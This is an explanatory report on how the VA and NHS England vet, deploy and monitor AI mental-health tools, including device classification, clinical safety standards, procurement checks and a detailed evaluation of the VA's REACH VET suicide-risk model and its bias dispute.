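# How the VA and the NHS vet, deploy and monitor AI tools for mental health

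## The two health systems and the checks a tool must pass

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and the National Health Service (NHS) in England both use artificial intelligence in mental health care. Staff use it to identify patients at raised risk of suicide, take referrals for talking therapy, guide people through therapy exercises, monitor inpatients and draft clinical notes. Some of these products are statistical models built for one task. Others are general-purpose chatbots, which will answer almost any request and were not designed for clinical use. Each health system has checks that a product should pass before it reaches patients, and most of those checks are designed for products with a stated task.

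The VA is a federal department. Its health arm, the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), runs hospitals and clinics and employs their staff, so one department can buy or build a tool and use it across the country. The NHS in England is also a national system, but local bodies buy most of its digital tools, and national organisations set the standards for what they buy. When Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues surveyed these local bodies in 2025 for *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, they wrote to 239 of them: 187 hospital, mental health and community trusts, 10 ambulance trusts and 42 integrated care boards, which plan and pay for care in an area.

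Suicide prevention is the VA's top clinical priority, according to the veterans' organisation DAV. The VA counted 6,398 veteran suicides in 2023, or 17.5 a day, and 61% of those who died had received no VA health care in their final year. This limits what software can do, because a model that reads VA medical records has little recent information about them. In *Ranking Member Takano's Statement on Annual Veterans Suicide Report*, Mark Takano, the senior Democrat on the House Veterans' Affairs Committee, called on the VA to address waits for mental health care.

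In England, the main pressure is long waits. The charity Mind published a report in August 2026 in response to growing waiting lists and the number of people ending up in emergency departments, according to TRFT Library and Knowledge Service's *Opening doors* (2026). The Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services, also found that waits were getting worse, according to the psychotherapists' body UKCP. Software that questions people before their first appointment could save clinicians some time.

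Suppose a company makes a chatbot for NHS Talking Therapies, England's free service for anxiety and depression, which people can join without seeing a doctor first. A person opens the service's website, describes what is wrong and completes two standard questionnaires, the PHQ-9 for depression and the GAD-7 for anxiety. An AI model then estimates how likely various conditions are and suggests how soon a clinician should call. In the NHS, law governs whether the chatbot counts as a medical device and how harm is reported once it is in use. The general product check is NHS policy, and an assessment of value for money is optional. The requirement for clinical safety documents falls somewhere between law and policy.

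### Intended purpose and device class

Medical device law applies to a product based on its intended purpose, which is what the manufacturer says it is for. The UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), last revised its guidance on applying this idea in July 2026. *Digital Mental Health Technology*, as the guidance is called, treats software as a medical device if it meets two conditions. The software must have a medical purpose, meaning that it performs a clinical task such as triage, monitoring or treatment for symptoms that a clinician would consider significant. It must also do more with information than store it, pass it on, display fixed pages or make a calculation that the user can easily check.

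A product that only books appointments has no medical purpose. The referral chatbot has one, because triage is on the MHRA's list of clinical tasks and the agency treats use within an NHS service as a sign that users may have a diagnosable condition. The chatbot also meets the functionality condition because it processes answers with AI. A fixed form that collects a name and date of birth counts as low functionality, while a generative chatbot that collects the same details in conversation counts as high.

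When deciding whether a product is a medical device, the MHRA considers its advertising, social media posts and how people use it, as well as its label. A company that describes its app as a well-being aid but promotes it as lowering the risk of depression must either treat it as a medical device or stop making that claim and make sure that clinicians are not recommending it for that use. This reasoning is harder to apply to ChatGPT, which OpenAI offers for almost any task.

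Medical devices fall into four classes by risk. The NHS Innovation Service lists bandages in class I, standard hearing aids in class IIa and ventilators in class IIb. In Great Britain, the classes apply to mental health software as follows.

| Class | What puts mental health software there | Who verifies it |
|---|---|---|
| I | No stricter rule applies | The manufacturer, which certifies its own product and registers it with the MHRA |
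| IIa | The software allows "direct diagnosis", for example by giving probabilities of conditions that clinicians rely on | An outside examiner: a UK approved body or an EU notified body |
| IIb | The software monitors vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger | An outside examiner, as for IIa |
| III | None of the British rules that the MHRA picks out for this software leads here | An outside examiner, as for IIa |

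The chatbot's class therefore depends on how much clinicians rely on its output. The class matters because manufacturers of class I products assess their own compliance. A similar product, which the MHRA uses as a worked example, is in class IIa. It uses AI to summarise patient information and report probabilities of mental health conditions, and professionals treat its output as decisive when they triage people and allocate treatment. A manufacturer that believes clinicians do not rely on its product in this way can claim class I, but it needs evidence before the product goes on sale and must keep checking afterwards. The MHRA suggests that the product could gather this evidence by requiring clinicians to note what else they relied on and by flagging cases where they overruled it.

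Northern Ireland follows newer EU rules, under which almost all mental health software that counts as a device is at least class IIa. It is class III if a decision based on its information could cause death or irreversible harm. Many app stores treat the UK as one market, so a company that sells through them has to satisfy both sets of rules and gains little from Britain's lenient class I.

### The supplier's and the buyer's safety cases

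Device certification covers a product but not the clinic that deploys it, so the NHS also has two standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160, for health IT systems, whether or not they are medical devices. DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to identify and reduce the hazards in its design and to set out the argument and evidence for safety in a clinical safety case. DCB0160 requires each organisation that deploys the product to do the same for its own setting, from installation through updates to retirement. Clinical safety officers, who are clinicians trained in digital safety, carry out the assessments.

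Suppose someone types a suicidal message into the chatbot at three in the morning. The manufacturer's safety case should cover whether the software recognises the message and what it displays in reply, while the trust's should cover where the alert goes and whether anyone is on duty to read it. Oskrochi and colleagues explain that a manufacturer can reuse its safety case for every customer, but each deploying organisation has to do its own assessment, even if a neighbouring trust has already assessed the same product.

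NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* gives a more qualified account of the standards' legal force than Oskrochi and colleagues, who call both legal requirements, and it is probably the safer guide. NHS England, which leads the service nationally, publishes the standards under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. The Act originally told NHS bodies to "have regard to" the standards, which means taking them into account and is a weaker duty than complying with them. Parliament has since strengthened the Act. A duty to comply came into force in July 2025, and since February 2026 the law has allowed that duty to extend to IT suppliers. But NHS England states that the current versions of the standards, which date from 2018, still carry the weaker duty, and that future versions are likely to use the new powers. It is reviewing both standards,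 partly because it considers that they do not adequately address AI.

Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to all 239 bodies in February and March 2025 to find out how often the safety cases exist. They asked how many digital health technologies each body had in use and how many of those had each safety case. By June, 204 had replied, and 178 of them said how many technologies they had in use, which added up to 14,747 deployments. A deployment is one product in one organisation, so a product in use at 50 trusts counts 50 times.

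Only 17.3% of deployments had both safety cases, while 8.7% had the manufacturer's alone, 4.6% had the deploying organisation's alone and 70.1% had neither. The shares come from slightly different sets of replies and do not add up to exactly 100. In the median hospital, mental health or community trust, 24.5% of tools had both safety cases. Thirteen organisations reported having both for every tool, and sixteen reported having both for none.

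These figures cover all digital tools, including old record systems, not just those for AI or mental health. They are also rough, because organisations reported on themselves and interpreted the definition differently. One trust counted 3 systems and another 1,115, and one respondent said only its five core record systems qualified. The researchers extrapolated their figure of more than 10,000 tools without documented assurance from the 5,982 that respondents reported. The study did not examine the quality of the documents, so some may be lightly edited templates, and a tool without documents is not necessarily dangerous. Two of the study's four authors also sell clinical safety services. Still, the numbers come from the NHS bodies themselves, and 17% would probably remain worrying after any correction.

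Individual trusts can do much better. *FOI/25/360*, Central London Community Healthcare NHS Trust's response to a February 2025 request with the same questions, reports 48 systems in use, 32 of which had both safety cases.

The researchers re-examined their data in 2026 to find out why compliance was so low. Replies pointed to poor understanding of the standards, weak record-keeping and a shortage of staff, according to the BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*. Organisations had on average about one full-time clinical safety officer each, and comments suggested that this overstated the time available, because staff usually did the work alongside another job. Nobody routinely monitors or enforces compliance, and the researchers would like the Care Quality Commission to do both.

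### DTAC and its 2026 revision

A buyer ought to notice a missing supplier safety case when it works through the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC), the NHS's baseline check for digital health products. The check covers clinical safety, data protection, technical security, interoperability, and usability and accessibility. According to NHS England's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC)*, the manufacturer fills in a standard form and updates it for each version of its product. The buyer then assesses the answers, with a senior officer accountable for each area, such as the chief clinical information officer for clinical safety. DTAC does not replace device certification, and it is NHS policy, though several of its parts, such as data protection, also have a basis in law.

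NHS England introduced a shorter form on 24 February 2026 and told buyers and suppliers to stop using the old one by 6 April. The new form has 25% fewer questions, largely because NHS England removed those that duplicated other processes. NHS England also dropped a requirement that the supplier's named clinical safety officer take NHS Digital's training. Oskrochi and colleagues had argued for stricter training requirements, saying that officers typically qualify after only 9 to 12 hours of instruction.

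A trust should carry out a DTAC assessment even when a company offers its product on trial, outside normal procurement, so a free chatbot pilot still needs one. But DTAC is not meant for software "sold for a general purpose that happens to be used in healthcare settings". NHS England's examples are HR and finance systems, but the wording could also describe a general-purpose chatbot on a clinician's desktop.

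### NICE, and how to read the evidence

The company can sell its chatbot to the NHS without an assessment by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which judges whether treatments and technologies are worth using. It may still want one, because a favourable verdict helps persuade cautious buyers. A young product would probably go through early-use assessment, which NICE used to call early value assessment. NICE (2025) specifies that the product must already have regulatory approval for use in the UK, so the company must still meet the device rules first.

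NICE's *Early-use HealthTech guidance assessments* sets out what the committee considers: whether it is plausible that the technology will meet a need the NHS is not meeting now and offer value for money, and whether the NHS can manage the clinical, financial and organisational risks of using it before the evidence is complete. The committee can advise against the product, restrict it to research or other non-core funding, or recommend its use while the company and the NHS collect more evidence. If it recommends early use, it names the evidence gaps that matter most for a later decision, which further study should normally be able to close within three years. NHS bodies should use the product in that period only if the planned data collection is going ahead.

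Such a recommendation allows core NHS funding but does not require anyone to buy the tool. By contrast, if a NICE technology appraisal of a medicine is positive, the NHS must fund it. According to Digital Health, NICE extended the technology appraisal programme to digital products from April 2026 and put them on the same legal footing as medicines.

An assessor would want to know how well the chatbot identifies people at serious risk. Suppose 1,000 people use it and 50 are at serious risk. If it flags 40 of those 50, its sensitivity (the share of true cases it catches) is 80%. If it also flags 95 of the other 950, then 40 of its 135 flags are correct, and its positive predictive value (the share of flags that are correct) is about 30%.

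If only 5 people in the 1,000 are at serious risk and the software performs as before, it catches 4 of the 5 and wrongly flags about 100 others. Sensitivity is still 80%, but the positive predictive value drops to about 4%. The rarer the outcome, the more false alarms there are for each true one, and suicide is rare even among patients whom clinicians consider high-risk. If a supplier quotes only sensitivity, buyers can't tell how much work the alerts will create.

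NICE compares benefit with cost using the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is one year of life in full health. Suppose the chatbot gets people into therapy sooner, which raises the average user's quality of life for six months from 0.6 to 0.7, on a scale where 1 is full health. The gain is 0.1 times half a year, or 0.05 QALYs. If the service costs an extra £500 per person, the NHS pays £10,000 per QALY. NICE can compare that figure with the cost per QALY of other things the NHS might buy. In an early-use assessment, where data are limited, much of the calculation rests on assumptions, and the committee decides how much weight to give it.

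### The contract, and what happens after launch

A trust or an integrated care board now decides whether to sign the contract. Even with a completed DTAC form, the buyer still has to judge whether the chatbot is good value and suits its own service. When one organisation buys on behalf of several, NHS England expects it to do the DTAC assessment, but the others must still make sure that what they deploy meets the requirements. The contract is the practical place to settle who tells whom when the AI model changes, because an upgrade can put both the DTAC answers and the safety cases out of date.

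Once the chatbot is in use, its manufacturer must follow new rules on post-market surveillance, the collection and review of safety and performance data after launch. The rules took effect in Great Britain on 16 June 2025 and require the manufacturer to have a written surveillance plan, gather feedback from users and report serious incidents to the regulator, the MHRA. An incident is serious if it led to death or a serious deterioration in someone's health, or could have done so in other circumstances. Indirect harm counts, including a delayed diagnosis or a lack of treatment, according to the MHRA's *The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024* (2025). If the chatbot wrongly gave a suicidal person low priority and a clinician relied on that, the manufacturer would very likely have to report it, even if the person came to no harm.

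The deadlines run from the day the manufacturer becomes aware of the incident:

- 2 calendar days for a serious threat to public health
- 10 days for a death, or for a serious deterioration that the manufacturer's risk analysis had not anticipated
- 15 days for a serious deterioration that it had anticipated (previously 30)

The manufacturer must also write a periodic report weighing the device's benefits against its risks, and update it at least every three years for class I, every two years for class IIa and every year for classes IIb and III. Manufacturers do not routinely send these reports to the MHRA, but must provide them within three working days if it asks. For the higher classes, the approved body that certified the device also reviews them. The choice between class I and class IIa therefore determines who examines the chatbot before launch and how closely anyone outside the company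 monitors it afterwards.

These duties do not cover software that is not a medical device, or devices that a healthcare organisation makes in-house, for which the MHRA has separate guidance. A trust that built its own referral chatbot would still have to meet the DTAC standards, but the 2, 10 and 15-day deadlines would not apply.

### The same chatbot at the VA

If the company offers its chatbot to the VA, the first check is by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States. Like the MHRA, the FDA considers a product's intended use. It sorts devices into classes I, II and III. The maker of a moderate-risk product usually needs FDA clearance before sale, and most often gets it by showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software from FDA regulation, provided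 that it serves health professionals and they can independently review the basis of its recommendations. A chatbot that questions patients directly and ranks them with an AI model is unlikely to qualify for that exemption. Device manufacturers must also report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA after sale.

The VA then has to approve the chatbot's security. Federal agencies may not run an information system without an authorization to operate, in which an official accepts the security and privacy risk on the agency's behalf. Because the authorization concerns the protection of the system and its data, it is not evidence that the chatbot triages people well.

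AI tools must also pass a test set by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. In an April 2025 memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), OMB director Russell Vought (2025) told agencies to take special precautions with "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests, including human health and safety. Having a human in charge of the decision does not by itself take a tool out of the category.

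Vought also listed uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact. In health care, these include the medically relevant functions of medical devices, and patient diagnosis, risk assessment or treatment. The referral chatbot would fall under that presumption. The VA could rebut it by documenting that the chatbot's output is not a principal basis for decisions, and would have to publish a summary of its reasons. The phrase "principal basis" is open to interpretation, and its meaning is central to a dispute over the VA's general-purpose chat tools.

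For each high-impact use, an agency must follow seven minimum practices:

1. Test the AI before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes, and prepare a plan to reduce the risks. An agency that cannot see the vendor's code or model may query the service and study the answers, or give the vendor test data and obtain the results.
2. Complete an impact assessment, which covers the intended purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, effects on privacy and civil rights, costs, and a schedule for reassessment. A reviewer inside the agency who had no part in the development comments on it, and a named official signs to accept the risk.
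3. Monitor performance and adverse effects after launch, so as to detect changes in the AI, its data or the context of use.
4. Train the people who operate the AI to interpret its output and manage its risks, and assess them periodically.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and accountability, with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. Give people whom an AI-enabled decision affects a timely human review and, where appropriate, a chance to appeal.
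7. Let users and the public give feedback, and use it in decisions about the AI.

The list goes further than the NHS checks in some respects, notably in offering appeals. But each agency applies the list to itself, and the independent reviewer is a colleague. Vought set no deadline for reporting harm to an outside body, whereas British manufacturers face one. The memorandum binds agencies as an instruction from the White House, but it gives patients no rights they could enforce.

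Agencies had 365 days, until April 2026, to document that they were following the practices, and must safely stop using any high-impact AI that does not comply. An agency's chief AI officer may waive a practice if following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, but must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them, though the agency should still apply the practices and let people opt out where possible. The VA could therefore try the chatbot on real patients before completing an impact assessment, whereas an NHS trust should have done its DTAC assessment by that stage.

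## REACH VET, the VA's suicide risk model

REACH VET (Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment) is the VA's programme for finding which of its patients are most likely to die by suicide. Each month a statistical model scores patients from their health records. Clinicians then review the care of the 0.1% with the highest scores at each facility and contact them. The VA built the programme itself and introduced it nationally in early 2017. The model has flagged more than 130,000 veterans since then, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk*. The VA switched to version 2.0 of the model in June 2025, but nearly all the published evidence concerns the original.

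### From 381 predictors to 61

By 2013 the VA already had suicide prevention coordinators, a 24-hour crisis line and a flag that staff could add to a high-risk patient's record. Clinicians judged risk mostly from experience and from what patients told them, which missed some patients at risk. In *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, a set of slides on the VA's work, John McCarthy reports that 72% of suicides occurred among patients who had screened negative on the PHQ-9 question about suicidal thoughts.

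Scientists at the VA and the National Institute of Mental Health therefore looked for warning signs in the records themselves. They took every VHA patient who died by suicide from 2009 to 2011 and 1% of those who survived each month. They fitted a model with 381 variables to one part of this data and checked it on the other. Then they tested its predictions over a year on all 5,969,662 patients alive on 30 September 2010.

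*Predictive Modeling and Concentration of the Risk of Suicide* (McCarthy, Bossarte and colleagues, 2015) measured the model's success by risk concentration, the suicide rate in a high-scoring group divided by the rate among all patients. In the validation data, the top 0.1% of patients died by suicide at 30 times the overall rate, the top 1% at 12 times and the top 5% at 5.7 times. Only 21% of the top 0.1% already had a high-risk flag on their record, so the model identified patients whom clinicians had not flagged.

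The VA wanted a smaller model that it could run every month, and brought in Ronald Kessler, a health policy professor at Harvard. Kessler told Government Executive (*Inside VA’s yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk*, 2025) that accuracy rises as a model gains variables, then levels off and eventually falls. It falls because of overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in past data that do not recur. The researchers used cross-validation to decide how many variables to keep, repeatedly fitting a model to nine-tenths of the data and testing it on the remaining tenth. They then chose the variables with penalised regression, which penalises large weights and so pushes the weakest ones to zero.

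They ended up with 61 predictors in a logistic regression, which multiplies each item in a patient's record by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₆₁x₆₁

Here p is the probability that the patient will die by suicide in the next 30 days. Each x is a predictor taken from the patient's record, such as a recent suicide attempt, a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, a prescription or the number of recent emergency visits. Each b is the weight given to that predictor. Some predictors combine two characteristics. For example, one applies only to patients who are both widowed and male.

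Kessler, Hwang and colleagues found that the 61-predictor model identified about as many suicides as the 381-predictor one (*Developing a practical suicide risk prediction model for targeting high-risk patients*, 2017). More complex machine learning methods did not do much better, and the VA chose the simpler regression.

At launch, the VA had good evidence that the model could rank patients by risk, but much less that contacting the patients it ranked highest would help them. David Shulkin, who then ran the VHA, had asked staff to start using the model as soon as possible. The VA piloted it in late 2016 and then went straight to using it nationally. It published its first evaluation of the effects on patients in 2021.

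### From the monthly score to the phone call

VA staff run the model each month on the records of everyone who has received VHA care in the past two years. Each facility gets a list of its own top 0.1%, so a veteran's place on the list depends partly on who else uses the same hospital. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked at seven facilities and found between 16 and 46 names on each list in June 2021. GAO's *Veteran Suicide* (2022) sets out what staff must do when a veteran first appears on one:

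1. A REACH VET coordinator, whom the facility's director appoints, opens the list on an internal dashboard. The coordinator picks a clinician for each veteran, normally the one who already provides the veteran's mental health care. For veterans without one, the job falls to primary care or mental health staff.
2. The coordinator tells the clinician and records this in the veteran's notes, within a week of the list's appearing.
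3. The clinician checks the record for gaps in care, such as missed appointments or a specialist service that could help.
4. The clinician contacts the veteran, explains the raised statistical risk, discusses extra care and writes a note. Steps 3 and 4 should take no more than another week.

Clinicians have no script for the conversation. Matthew Miller, the VA's head of suicide prevention, told Government Executive that they mention the raised risk, offer resources and ask what would help. Extra care may include more frequent contact or a safety plan, which is a written list of steps to take in a crisis. If the model flags the same veteran again the next month, the clinician decides whether to call again. GAO counted 351,234 identifications between February 2017 and June 2021, and 72% of them were repeats. The model flagged more than 1,400 veterans over 20 times each.

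Because clinicians record these steps in standard notes, the VA can track them nationally. McCarthy gives the figures for three months:

| Step | March 2017 | December 2018 | September 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator acknowledged the name | 87% | 98% | 100% |
| Clinician acknowledged the name | 51% | 91% | 99% |
| Clinician evaluated the veteran's care | 46% | 88% | 99% |
| Clinician tried to contact the veteran | 43% | 86% | 99% |
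| Share of those attempts that succeeded | 74% | 71% | 89% |

According to the 2021 figures, clinicians failed to reach about one in eight flagged veterans. *The Veterans Health Administration REACH VET Program* reports that providers had contacted 98% of flagged veterans by October 2020, but this figure probably includes unsuccessful attempts. Suicide prevention coordinators told Government Executive that large caseloads and small teams made it hard to follow up with veterans who did not respond.

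The tracking confirms that staff wrote the required notes but doesn't measure whether care improved. Officials at all seven facilities raised doubts about this with GAO, saying they already knew most of the veterans on their lists because those veterans were already in treatment. GAO found that 76% of the 98,814 veterans whom the model flagged had no earlier high-risk flag. This is consistent with the officials' account, because a veteran can see a psychiatrist every week without having that flag. The VA's unpublished internal reviews also suggested that the model may mainly identify people who already receive the most intensive mental health care.

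VA officials proposed a pilot that would direct outreach to high-scoring patients who were becoming less engaged in treatment, which seems a better use of a coordinator's time. An official at one facility said that newly diagnosed cancer patients could also benefit, since the model flags them because they use hospitals heavily and they often have no contact with mental health staff.

### Why most flagged patients will not die by suicide

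Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET*, reconstructed the original model's scores for five months of 2018 and counted suicides over the following 30 days. These are the averages for one month:

- The model scored 6,277,109 patients.
- Of those patients, 179 died by suicide.
- The top 0.1% contained 6,276 patients.
- Of those 6,276, an average of 3.4 died by suicide.

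The positive predictive value is 3.4 divided by 6,276, or 0.054%, which means that about 1 in 1,850 flagged patients died by suicide. Sensitivity is 3.4 divided by 179, so the model had flagged only 1.9% of the patients who died by suicide.

If a perfect model had put all 179 of these patients on a list of the same length, the list would still have contained 6,097 others, so 97% of flagged patients would have survived the month. The low positive predictive value is therefore largely unavoidable, given how many people the VA chooses to flag and how few die in any month. The low sensitivity is a real weakness, because a perfect model would have missed none of the 179.

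A random list of 6,276 patients would do far worse than the model, including someone who died by suicide only about once every six months. Harris and colleagues found that patients in the top 0.1% died by suicide at 19 times the rate of other patients. The figure in the 2015 validation was 30 times, but these two results don't show that the model got worse. The earlier test covered a full year and a different version of the model, and the margin of error around the newer figure runs from 12 to 31.

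A longer list would include more of the patients who die by suicide, but the average risk among those listed would be lower. In the 2017 study by Kessler and colleagues, the best method placed 28.1% of suicides in the top 5% of patients. At that rate, a monthly list of about 314,000 people would have included about 50 of the 179 deaths in the 2018 figures. Clinicians would have 50 times as many people to contact, and only about 1 in 6,200 of them would die by suicide that month. Kessler now favours a model for recently hospitalised patients, which he told Government Executive could find three times as many of those who die by suicide for the same money and effort.

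The case for the programme is stronger if it aims to prevent suicide attempts as well as deaths. Harris and colleagues found that 325 of the 6,276 flagged patients, or 5.2%, attempted suicide or died by it within 30 days. For a clinician deciding whom to call, that is about 1 in 19 patients, compared with 1 in 1,850 when only deaths are counted. The list still missed 85.5% of attempts and deaths combined.

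These figures have two limits. The programme was already running in 2018, so outreach may have prevented some deaths among flagged patients, though Harris and colleagues think the effect was small. They also appear to have ranked all patients in a single national list, whereas the VA makes a separate list for each facility. Neither limit is likely to change the general conclusion. According to GAO, the VA acknowledges in its own strategy that focusing outreach on small high-risk groups cannot significantly reduce the overall veteran suicide rate.

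### The 2021 evaluation

Comparing flagged patients before and after the model flags them would be a misleading test of the programme. People often enter the top 0.1% just after a crisis, such as a suicide attempt or a hospital stay, and many would improve without any outreach, an effect known as regression to the mean.

McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, addressed the problem with a "triple differences" design. They studied 173,313 people in four groups. Two groups came from the programme's first period, March 2017 to December 2018. One was patients in the top 0.1%, and the other was patients just below the cut-off, between the top 0.1% and 0.3%. For the other two groups, the researchers ran the model on records from March 2014 to December 2015, before the programme existed, and took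 the same two tiers. They measured how each group changed from the six months before patients entered their tier to the six months after.

All four groups were necessary because a simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated the programme's effect on suicide attempts. After the programme began, the share of top-tier patients with a documented attempt fell by 10 percentage points, compared with 4 points in the tier below, a difference of 6. In 2014 and 2015, when nobody was contacting patients in these tiers because of a score, the shares also fell, by 7 points and 3 points, a difference of 4. Subtracting 4 from 6 leaves only 2 of the 10 points that regression to the mean and general trends do not explain.

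The table gives the main results, adjusted for age and sex. New safety plans and deaths have no "before" measurement, so for these the researchers skipped the third step and compared only the tiers across the two periods.

| Outcome over six months | Difference linked to REACH VET | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Completed outpatient appointments | 0.31 more per person | 0.06 to 0.55 more |
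| Scheduled appointments missed | 1 percentage point fewer | 1 to 2 points fewer |
| New safety plan, among people with none in the past two years | 7.7 points more | 5.6 to 9.7 points more |
| Inpatient mental health admissions | 0.08 fewer per person | 0.05 to 0.10 fewer |
| Days with an emergency department visit | 0.03 fewer per person | 0.01 to 0.06 fewer |
| Any documented suicide attempt | 5 points fewer | 3 to 6 points fewer |
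| Death by suicide | 0.07 points more | 0.06 fewer to 0.19 more |

Admissions fell by about 8 for every 100 flagged patients. The total number of outpatient mental health visits did not change significantly. Suicide attempts fell by 5 percentage points, which is the most quoted result, though people usually call it "a 5% reduction". The fall was only 2 points before adjustment for age and sex, a large difference for an adjustment of this kind, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

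The comparison makes it plausible that the programme caused these improvements, but it isn't a randomised trial. It removes the effect of anything that influenced both tiers equally, but not the effect of another change that happened at the same time and helped the top tier more. For example, the VHA adopted standard suicide screening for all patients in 2018, which may have helped those at highest risk most. The researchers also checked whether the groups were already following different trends before the model identified them. Some difference remained even in the triple comparison for every outcome except the appointment measures, although they describe it as close to zero.

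The study probably understated the benefit in other ways too. Clinicians who pay closer attention to a patient are more likely to learn of a suicide attempt and record it, which would make the programme look less effective. The researchers also counted every flagged patient, including the many whom clinicians did not try to contact in the early months.

The study could not show which part of the programme helped. It also did not test whether the model is the best way to choose patients. A simpler rule, such as calling everyone who has recently left a psychiatric ward, might have produced similar gains. Most of the researchers worked for the VA, including some who had built the original model.

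The study was too small to show whether the programme prevents deaths. In the part of the sample with cause-of-death data, 84 of 30,288 flagged patients (0.28%) died by suicide within six months, compared with 92 of 36,602 (0.25%) before the programme. McCarthy and colleagues estimated that they would need at least 430,598 observations to detect a 10% reduction in suicides, about three times as many as they had.

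Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, repeated the analysis with more patients and up to two years of follow-up, and again found no link between the programme and deaths from suicide or any other cause. After two years the estimated suicide risk was 8% lower, but the confidence interval ranged from 32% lower to 24% higher, which is compatible with a worthwhile benefit, no effect or some harm. Dent and colleagues calculated that they would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference over one year. The VA flagged fewer than 100,000 different veterans in the programme's first four and a half years, so better data on deaths will take a long time to collect.

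Dent and colleagues suggest that the programme may work less well for men or for people who use more lethal methods. People who die by suicide are more often male than those who survive an attempt, and tend to be older and in poorer physical health.

The VA's chief AI officer, Charles Worthington, told Congress that REACH VET had improved outpatient care and reduced suicide attempts, which matches this evidence. Shulkin told Government Executive that research showed the programme was saving lives, but neither study found that. FOX 5 Atlanta's *VA releases annual veteran suicide prevention report, prevention remains top clinical priority* (2026) reports that suicide rates fell among veterans enrolled in VA health care and rose among those who were not. REACH VET flags one patient in a thousand, so it is unlikely to account for much of the difference.

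### The dispute over sex and race

In March 2024 the veterans' organisation DAV criticised REACH VET for using male veterans as its baseline and leaving out military sexual trauma (sexual assault or harassment during service). Two months later the nonprofit newsroom The Fuller Project published an investigation, which appeared in The Markup as *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help* (2024). It reported that the model favoured white men and gave extra weight to veterans who were "divorced and male" or "widowed and male", but to no group of women. The model also left out intimate partner violence, which, like military sexual trauma, raises suicide risk among women veterans.

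The omissions were awkward for the VA because the suicide rate among women veterans rose 24% from 2020 to 2021, compared with about 6% among men. About one in three women and one in 50 men tell their VA provider that they have experienced military sexual trauma.

Miller replied that the VA had considered military sexual trauma along with hundreds of other variables and had left it out because it was not among the strongest predictors. He said that being male, and especially a white male, predicted suicide better than the clinical factors that mainly affect women, and that divorce or the death of a spouse raised risk only among men. Another VA official told Government Executive that the model prioritises whoever is at highest risk, but acknowledged that being male raises a patient's score (*VA is updating its AI suicide risk model to reach more women*).

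Miller's explanation makes statistical sense but does not fully answer the critics. Many survivors of sexual trauma already have diagnoses of depression or past suicide attempts in their records, and once a model includes those, the trauma itself may add little predictive power. But more than 90% of the patients in the 2021 evaluation were men. In a group like that, a variable can be a strong predictor for women and still barely improve the model's overall accuracy, so a procedure that keeps only the strongest predictors will tend to drop it. Naomi Mathis of DAV also said that many veterans never report the trauma. A factor that is often missing from the records will look like a weaker predictor than it is.

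Women made up 7% of the top 0.1% in the evaluation, while The Markup's figures suggest that they are about 9% of VA patients. That gap does not show that the model underrates women's risk, because men have a higher suicide rate. A proper test would compare predicted and actual suicides among women separately. This is hard to do for the flagged group, because the 2018 figures imply only about three suicides a year among flagged women if they die by suicide at the same rate as flagged men. The VA said it had tested whether the model estimated risk fairly across major demographic groups, but it declined to give The Fuller Project data on the veterans it had flagged.

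The model also uses race. If being white adds to a patient's score, a Black veteran with an otherwise identical record will score lower and may miss the cut-off. The VA could defend this as accurate prediction. Meredith Broussard, who studies technology at New York University, doubted the model's accuracy and said that when an algorithm favours the majority group, systemic bias is the most likely reason. The published studies do not report the model's accuracy by race, so they cannot show who is right.

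### Version 2.0 and the bill in Congress

The VA was already working on a new model, and in October 2024 an official said that the department would check it for performance and bias before using it. The VA was considering adding variables such as military sexual trauma, intimate partner violence, pregnancy, endometriosis, fibroids and ovarian cysts. It had hoped to launch version 2.0 in early 2025 but launched it in June. The final model includes military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence and no longer uses race or ethnicity.

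Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* summarises how researchers developed REACH VET 2.0. They used records of more than 7 million veterans from 2016 to 2019 and about 650 candidate predictors, including information about the areas where veterans live. They used ensemble methods, which combine the predictions of several models, instead of a single regression. The laboratory reports that version 2.0 finds more cases, concentrates risk more strongly and performs equitably across demographic groups.

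Newer data should help, since the original model had used the same weights since 2017. But the new data end in 2019, before the sharp rise in suicides among women veterans in 2021. Race may still influence the scores even though it was removed as a variable, because neighbourhood details can partly stand in for it. The test for equitable performance is therefore more informative than the list of variables. A model that combines several others is also harder to explain to clinicians, who have to tell veterans why the VA is calling.

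The outcome studies all cover the original model, and Dent and colleagues' data stop in 2021. It is not yet known whether version 2.0 leads to fewer suicide attempts or deaths, or whether it finds more people who are not already in intensive treatment. Those results matter more than a further gain in accuracy, because the low base rate of suicide limits how much accuracy can improve.

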